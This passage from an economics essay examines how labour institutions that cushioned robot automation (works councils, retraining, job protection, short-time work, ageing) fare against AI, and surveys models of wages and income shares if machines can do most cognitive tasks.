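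Few office unions could match even the limited success of Hyundai's workers. They can stop an assembly line that brings in billions of won an hour, and nearly 40,000 of them belong to one union. Insurance clerks are less likely to be unionised, and during a strike their employer could give some of their work to the software they object to.

### Can training keep up?

After robots arrived in Germany, many production workers moved to other jobs in the same plant. Retraining workers for such moves works if the company has other jobs to offer and the new skill stays useful long enough to repay the cost of training. AI makes both conditions less certain.

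German apprenticeship rules change slowly. The rules for office clerks date largely from 2014. A revision typically takes one to two years and an office apprenticeship lasts three, so the first apprentices trained entirely under new rules would finish four or five years after talks on the revision began, and ChatGPT has existed for only four.

The delay matters less than it seems, because the regulations set minimum skills and usually don't prescribe particular products. A company can teach its apprentices to use an AI model without waiting for new rules. The harder problem is that apprentices learn by doing simple work, such as sorting invoices or answering routine letters, and AI now does much of it. A company that no longer needs people for this work has less reason to take on apprentices, whatever the regulations require them to learn.

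Short courses can change faster. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, though it doesn't specify how many hours of training they need. Such courses help people use AI in their current jobs but don't prepare them for a different occupation.

The best evidence on retraining workers exposed to AI comes from the United States. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph, 2025) covers 1.6 million periods of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023 and compares trainees with similar jobseekers who received only help with their job search. Training raised earnings for people from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about 25% less than for people from less exposed occupations.

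The choice of new occupation also mattered. Workers from exposed occupations who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who took more general training. The first result supports retraining, since most of the benefit remained, but the second weakens the case for it, because governments often encourage people to train for AI-intensive work. Korea, for example, has paid for many young people to take courses in programming, one of the industries where youth employment has fallen most.

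The two results may not hold for lawyers or accountants, because most of the trainees had low incomes. People who choose a course may also be more determined than those who only want help with their applications. Nearly all of the data come from before generative AI was widely used.

Office workers have an advantage over welders because companies already prefer to train them. Battisti and colleagues found that German firms that reorganised increased training far more for graduates than for unqualified staff, and graduates are often the people most exposed to AI. This helps graduates who have a job but not those looking for one, because employers rarely train people they haven't hired.

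### Job protection and short-time work

German dismissal law made it expensive to replace factory workers, and robots took over tasks slowly enough that most of the job losses could happen through ordinary departures. The law protects office clerks too, but it doesn't stop a company from giving a clerk's tasks to software. German courts generally accept that decision and check only how the company carries it out.

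These rules help new workers least, because a company can hire someone on a fixed-term contract for up to two years without giving a reason. If AI takes over part of a team's work, the company's cheapest response is to let those contracts expire and hire nobody.

Job protection can't be the main reason young people are losing out, because their employment has fallen in AI-exposed occupations both in the United States, where employers can dismiss people very easily, and in Denmark, where they can do so fairly easily. Job protection may still discourage hiring, as critics argue. An employer that doesn't know which tasks AI will be able to do in three years takes a risk with every permanent contract, and the risk is larger where dismissal is expensive. Loosening German law would probably help entrants less than critics hope, and it would make it easier to dismiss older staff, who rarely find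 new work once they lose a job.

Short-time work saved jobs in the pandemic because most of the lost work came back. The scheme requires the loss of work to be temporary, and normally lasts no more than a year. If an AI model permanently takes over a third of a translator's work, cutting the translator's hours by a third only delays the decision about whether to keep the job. The scheme could still help if an ordinary slump hits offices while they are introducing AI, because companies sometimes use a slump to cut jobs they already planned to automate. It doesn't help people entering the workforce, who have no hours to cut. Critics also say it keeps workers in shrinking firms when growing firms could use them.

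Germany has created a version of short-time work for permanent change. Since April 2024, the employment agency has replaced part of the net pay that workers lose while they train for a different job with the same employer, at the same rate as in short-time work. The company pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours. Structural change must affect at least a fifth of the company's workforce, or a tenth if it has fewer than 250 employees.

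This suits AI better than short-time work does, but it was designed for companies that change in one large step. AI may instead take over a few of everyone's tasks, so that nobody needs a new occupation at any one time. All but the smallest firms also need an agreement with a works council or union, which most office employers don't have.

### Do the retirements come in the right places?

An ageing workforce softened the effect of robots because many retirees had done the tasks the robots took over. AI mostly affects occupations other than those with the worst shortages. Japan's economy ministry projected in 2025 that by 2040 the country would have about 2.1 million more clerical workers than clerical jobs, but lack about 3.3 million people who could work with AI and robots. Japanese job centres already have more than two applicants for every general office vacancy, while care homes and building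 firms struggle to recruit.

Surplus clerks can't fill these vacancies quickly. Becoming a nurse in Germany takes three years, and someone who has spent fifteen years in an office may not want to lift patients or lay bricks. School-leavers can choose these occupations more easily. An ageing population therefore gives young people more job options, though not in the work most graduates trained for.

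Some offices do lack staff. The German civil service federation dbb estimates that public services are short of more than half a million people, including in tax offices, local administration, schools and hospitals. dbb represents public employees and has an interest in a high figure, but a large share of them will retire within ten years, so the shortage is clearly set to grow. AI displaces no one if it processes tax returns that nobody was available to process.

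Even in these offices, retirement can absorb only slow change, and it does so at the expense of recruits.

The table shows what each institution did for workers when robots arrived, and whether the condition it relied on still holds for AI as companies use it now.

| Institution | What it did with robots | Condition it relied on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works councils | Kept production workers in their plants | A council exists and hears about the machine before it arrives | Partly. Councils have rights over company software but hardly any over private accounts, and cover few offices |
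| Strong company unions | Won job guarantees for their members | Members can stop production | Rarely in offices. Even Hyundai's union won no veto |
| Retraining and apprenticeship | Moved some workers to other jobs in the firm | The firm has other jobs, and the new skills last | Partly for existing staff. Firms have less simple work on which to train beginners |
| Dismissal protection | Made it cheaper to shrink through departures than dismissals | Jobs disappear no faster than people leave | So far, mostly yes for existing staff, but it gives entrants almost nothing |
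| Short-time work | Kept staff in place through slumps | The work comes back | Only if an ordinary slump caused the loss |
| Ageing workforce | Let retirements absorb lost jobs | The people retiring did the tasks that machines took over | In some public offices. Most shortages are in care and skilled trades |

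## What fails if machines can do most cognitive tasks?

Works councils, retraining and job protection can still help many office workers, because AI takes over only some of the tasks in most jobs. Economists have modelled what would happen if machines could do most or all cognitive tasks. Their predictions about pay differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether any essential tasks would be left for people and how quickly companies could build the machines.

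### How far machines have got

Some of the best figures on how much skilled work AI can do alone come from AI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often coding agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, finish work assigned by the company's researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

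These averages combine very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due to better ability alone. Somebody also still has to find the failures, so a 79% success rate doesn't eliminate 79% of the job.

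The agents are expensive, too. The median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, roughly ten times what an average full-time employee in Germany earns in a day. An insurer wouldn't pay that to replace a clerk, though a clerk's tasks probably need much less computing.

### If some essential tasks stay human

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with a σ of 0.3. Output then depends on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. If machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and nothing else changed, output would grow by this factor:

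(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. Automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

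The remaining human tasks become bottlenecks that limit total output however cheap the other tasks are, and the people doing them can earn more. In the same calculation, cognitive tasks no longer cost anything, so the third of income that paid for them goes to physical workers and the owners of capital. Physical workers' share of GDP rises from a third to a half, and their pay rises by nearly 80%. Total pay still falls by about 11%, because cognitive workers earn nothing.

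Those workers would presumably look for physical jobs. If all of them found one, and the two groups were equally large and productive, the number of physical workers would double. With the same stock of buildings and machines, the formula implies that everyone would earn about 63% less than before automation. High profits would attract investment, and pay would recover as companies built more equipment. A bottleneck task therefore pays well only if few people can do it or equipment keeps pace with the number of workers.

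Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, show how a worker can gain from partial automation. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because in their model one badly done task spoils the whole product. Suppose a lawyer divides the day equally between four tasks, and doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If a machine takes over two tasks and does them as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend twice as long on each of the other two. The quality of both doubles, and because the model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, the value of the case quadruples.

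Measures of exposure that only count the tasks a machine can do overstate job losses. But a lawyer gains from automation only while there are other tasks to spend the saved time on, and someone whose whole job is one task, such as transcribing recordings, has none. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas therefore expects the outcome to depend partly on how many tasks a job has.

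In the long run, who receives most of the income could depend on the last few percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and all income goes to workers. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share stays at about 37%. When automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which case we are in.

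### If machines can do every essential task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that machines can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives energy, food, logistics, science and security as likely examples. He calls other work supplementary. This may include hospitality, the arts, customer support and the work of judges. People may value this work highly, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

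In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even if they are inefficient at it. If people alone did some essential task, it would hold back the whole economy, and its price would keep rising until even a very wasteful machine was worth running.

From then on, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If the computing needed to do a tax adviser's work for a year cost 30,000 euros, clients would have no reason to pay the adviser more. In Restrepo's model, the amount of computing needed and its price both settle at fixed levels, so pay stops growing while output keeps growing with the supply of computing. The labour share therefore falls towards zero. The same limit on pay applies to supplementary work that people still do, because companies would automate it if wages exceeded the cost of the computing.

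Computing could stay scarce for a long time, which would keep the cap high. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can do about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But many office tasks probably take much less computing than a whole brain provides, since existing AI models can already do some of them.

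Restrepo also argues that total pay can't fall below its pre-AGI level, because a group of workers could always live without AI and produce what they did before. This holds if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, he notes, the group would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. The argument covers only total pay, so an occupation could lose most of its income while others gain.

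How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and pay changes smoothly. If computing is plentiful and the limit is what the software can do, companies adopt each advance at once. Workers with a particular skill may then earn a high premium for the last task that machines can't do, and lose that premium as soon as software can do that task.

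### When automation outruns investment

Restrepo mostly describes the long run. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) looks at the years before it and finds that wages rise and then fall. They rise at first because machines take over some tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the rest. As machines become able to do more tasks, the existing machines are spread more thinly and people crowd into the few tasks that remain. Eventually there are too many people for those tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines.

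In the model, this happens once

machines per worker ≤ Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and one machine does as much as one worker. With one machine per worker, people lose their advantage once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten per worker, they keep it until machines can do 91% of tasks. More investment therefore protects wages for longer, but the fall can then be steep. In one example with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

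Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios in which investment responds to automation:

| Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Machines can do every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
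| A burst of automation, with many harder tasks left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

If the pace of automation stayed constant, wages would grow fastest when machines took over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. If machines took over more than 18% a year, wages would collapse, ending up nearly two thirds below their initial level with the paper's starting values. The 9% and 18% figures aren't forecasts, because they depend on an assumed return on investment so high that the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation.

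Restrepo's conclusion that total pay can't fall seems to contradict this because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo starts with labour as the only input, while Korinek and Suh start with machines that already make workers more productive. In both models, pay can fall as far as what people would earn without machines, which is far less than workers earn today.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model show that the long-run path of wages is uncertain. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. But if machines speed up research, new technology could make all work more productive and raise wages again after a collapse.

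### How much growth would keep pay unchanged?

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of output, people do 60% of the tasks and machines do 40%. Each group's share of income equals its share of tasks, so people earn 60 units. If machines take over tasks until people do only 10%, people receive 10% of the income, and output must reach 600 units, six times its old level, for them to earn 60 again.

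Sixfold growth takes about 90 years at 2% a year, 26 years at 7% and 11 years at 18%. Machine owners' income rises from 40 to 540 over that growth, so if each machine earns as much as before, the economy needs 13.5 times as many machines. An economy that automates quickly but builds machines slowly will have lower total pay for years, even if it produces more every year.

People's share of income matches their share of tasks only if σ is exactly 1. If the remaining human tasks are weak links, as Jones and Tonetti assume, people who do a tenth of the tasks could receive much more than a tenth of the income. In their model, unlimited automation of 95% of tasks multiplies output by only 3.6, but the income eventually goes to the people who do the other 5%. If Restrepo is right that those tasks won't be essential, the human share of income will shrink towards zero instead.

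### Where each cushion breaks

Retraining works only if there are tasks for people to move into, and if machines can't do those tasks until the training has repaid its cost. A 20,000-euro course costs 1,000 euros a year if the worker uses it for twenty years, but 10,000 a year if machines can do the new job after two. The OpenAI agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. If other fields changed that fast, a year-long course could be out of date by the time it ended.

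Works councils made a difference in German factories mainly where employers could easily replace workers with other people. Those employers still needed somebody on the production line, so they had to bargain with the council. A council's bargaining power depends on workers being costly to do without. If a machine saves a company 50,000 euros a year and the council can win 30,000 euros in severance pay, the company recovers the severance in about seven months. It could also buy the finished work from a supplier without a council.

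Successful bargaining may even encourage companies to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that companies tend to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere, since replacing these workers saves the most. Unions and councils often try to win this kind of premium. As long as machines can do only some tasks, workers may keep part of the premium by giving up something else, as Volkswagen's workers gave up pay rises for a job guarantee.

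Reallocation works only if machines affect some industries less than others. When German car plants hired fewer people, business services hired more. AI that could do most cognitive tasks would affect IT companies and car makers' offices at the same time, leaving mostly physical work, care and jobs in which customers want a person. Many people could work in these jobs, but the earlier calculation showed that pay could fall sharply if everyone moved into them before investment caught up.

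Export success wouldn't help much either, because it depends on automating before competitors do. German and Japanese manufacturers had years to build up their lead in robots, but their foreign competitors can get a new AI model on the same day they do.

Ageing helps only while labour is scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, a smaller workforce raises wages as long as people do tasks that machines can't. Once some people have to compete directly with machines, it no longer does, because machines can replace those who retire. Automation could also outpace ageing. If machines took over half of Korea's work by 2050 and output stayed the same, the economy would need 50 workers for every 100 it employs now. Even with the projected fall in its working-age population, it would have about 65, leaving about 15 without work.

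Social insurance funded from wages loses revenue when total wages fall. German employees and employers together pay roughly 42% of gross pay into the public pension, health, care and unemployment schemes. In the invented economy, these contributions would fall from 25 units when people earned 60 to about 4 when they earned 10, while more people claimed benefits. The employment agency uses contributions to fund short-time work and retraining. In the pandemic it used up a reserve of about 26 billion euros within two years and needed help from the federal budget, although nearly all of the lost jobs and hours were temporary. Contributions also make people more expensive to employ and are not charged on machines, so raising the rates to fill the gap would give companies another reason to automate.

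### What might keep people in work

The most common reply to these scenarios is that people will still be needed for physical and care work. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks, such as helping someone with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class, for at least several decades. Robots in Japanese nursing homes so far mostly alert or assist staff, which supports this view.

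Whether these tasks can protect pay permanently depends on how far computing power can grow. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if it grows without limit, people keep essential work only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. If computing power has an upper limit, it is enough for such a task to be very expensive to automate. The world's supply of computing is finite, so the second case seems more realistic for the next few decades. But the cost of automation also depends on robots, and Korinek and Suh expect progress in AI models to help machines do physical work too.

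People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, and he asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for a football match or a concert, where the audience comes to see people perform. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services from other people, however rich they became, the labour share couldn't fall below a tenth. Nobody knows how much of their income people would actually spend this way.

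Governments can also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They calculate that if machines could do every task within 20 years, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would not need to limit automation for the first 14 years. After that it would slow automation down, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had. No country could easily keep this up while its neighbours grew rich. The limits may also lose public support, for example if AI judges turned out to be fairer than human ones. Requiring a person to sign documents protects even fewer jobs, since one accountant can sign what a hundred machines produce.

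Finally, adoption could be slow. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. But when they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Both simulations are weak forecasts, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines took over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

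Much of today's work may also never be automated because it matters little for growth, according to Restrepo in Fortune (2026), who suggests that computing may go to problems such as fusion energy instead. This would preserve familiar jobs, but their pay would still be below the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit is the cost of having people check what machines produce. If companies use much more AI than they can check, they will produce work that looks useful but isn't. Checking could employ many experienced people, but it offers less to beginners, who would have lost the simple work they learn from. Machines may also learn to do much of the checking.

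### Income that doesn't depend on work

Some proposals would still work if most people earned little. The table uses the same invented economy, in which people used to earn 60 out of 100 and now receive 10% of all income. It shows how much machine income the state would have to redistribute to replace the lost pay.

| Total output after automation | Pay | Income from machines | Share of machine income needed to bring pay back to 60 |
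|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 56% |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | 22% |
| 600 | 60 | 540 | 0% |

Redistribution is hardest early on, when machines have taken over the tasks but output has not yet grown. A high tax on capital at that point could also discourage the investment needed for wages to recover. Capital can move abroad, and the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so Germany, Japan and Korea might lose wages at home while the profits went to other countries. Taxes on consumption or land are harder to escape. Value added tax applies to spending whether the money came from wages or shares, although it takes a larger part of poor households' income.

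Restrepo mentions a universal income or, alternatively, treating computing as a public resource like land, so that everyone receives part of what it earns. Alaska does something similar with oil. It put part of its oil revenue into a public fund that pays every resident a dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, whether or not they work. A fund like this needs assets before it can pay anyone, and a government that waits to buy shares in AI companies until they are worth much more will get a smaller stake for its money.

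Shared ownership doesn't always reach people without jobs. Hyundai's workers received 15 shares each in their August agreement, but young people the company never hired received none. Japan's and Korea's public pension funds own many shares, so part of the profits from AI will go to future pensioners. But people build up much of their pension by working. Germany pays pensions mainly from current contributions and has no comparable fund. Wage subsidies, job guarantees and short-time pay also depend on jobs. Germany's basic income support does not, since the state pays it from general taxes to anyone without enough to live on. But tax on wages provides about a quarter of the country's tax revenue, and the government would have to replace that money.

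None of these payments would give people the bargaining power they have now. Hyundai's workers won concessions because the company lost billions of won when they stopped working. If machines did all the essential work, a strike would cost employers little, and people would have to protect their incomes mainly by voting. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed", and that people would therefore also lose the sense that others need their work.
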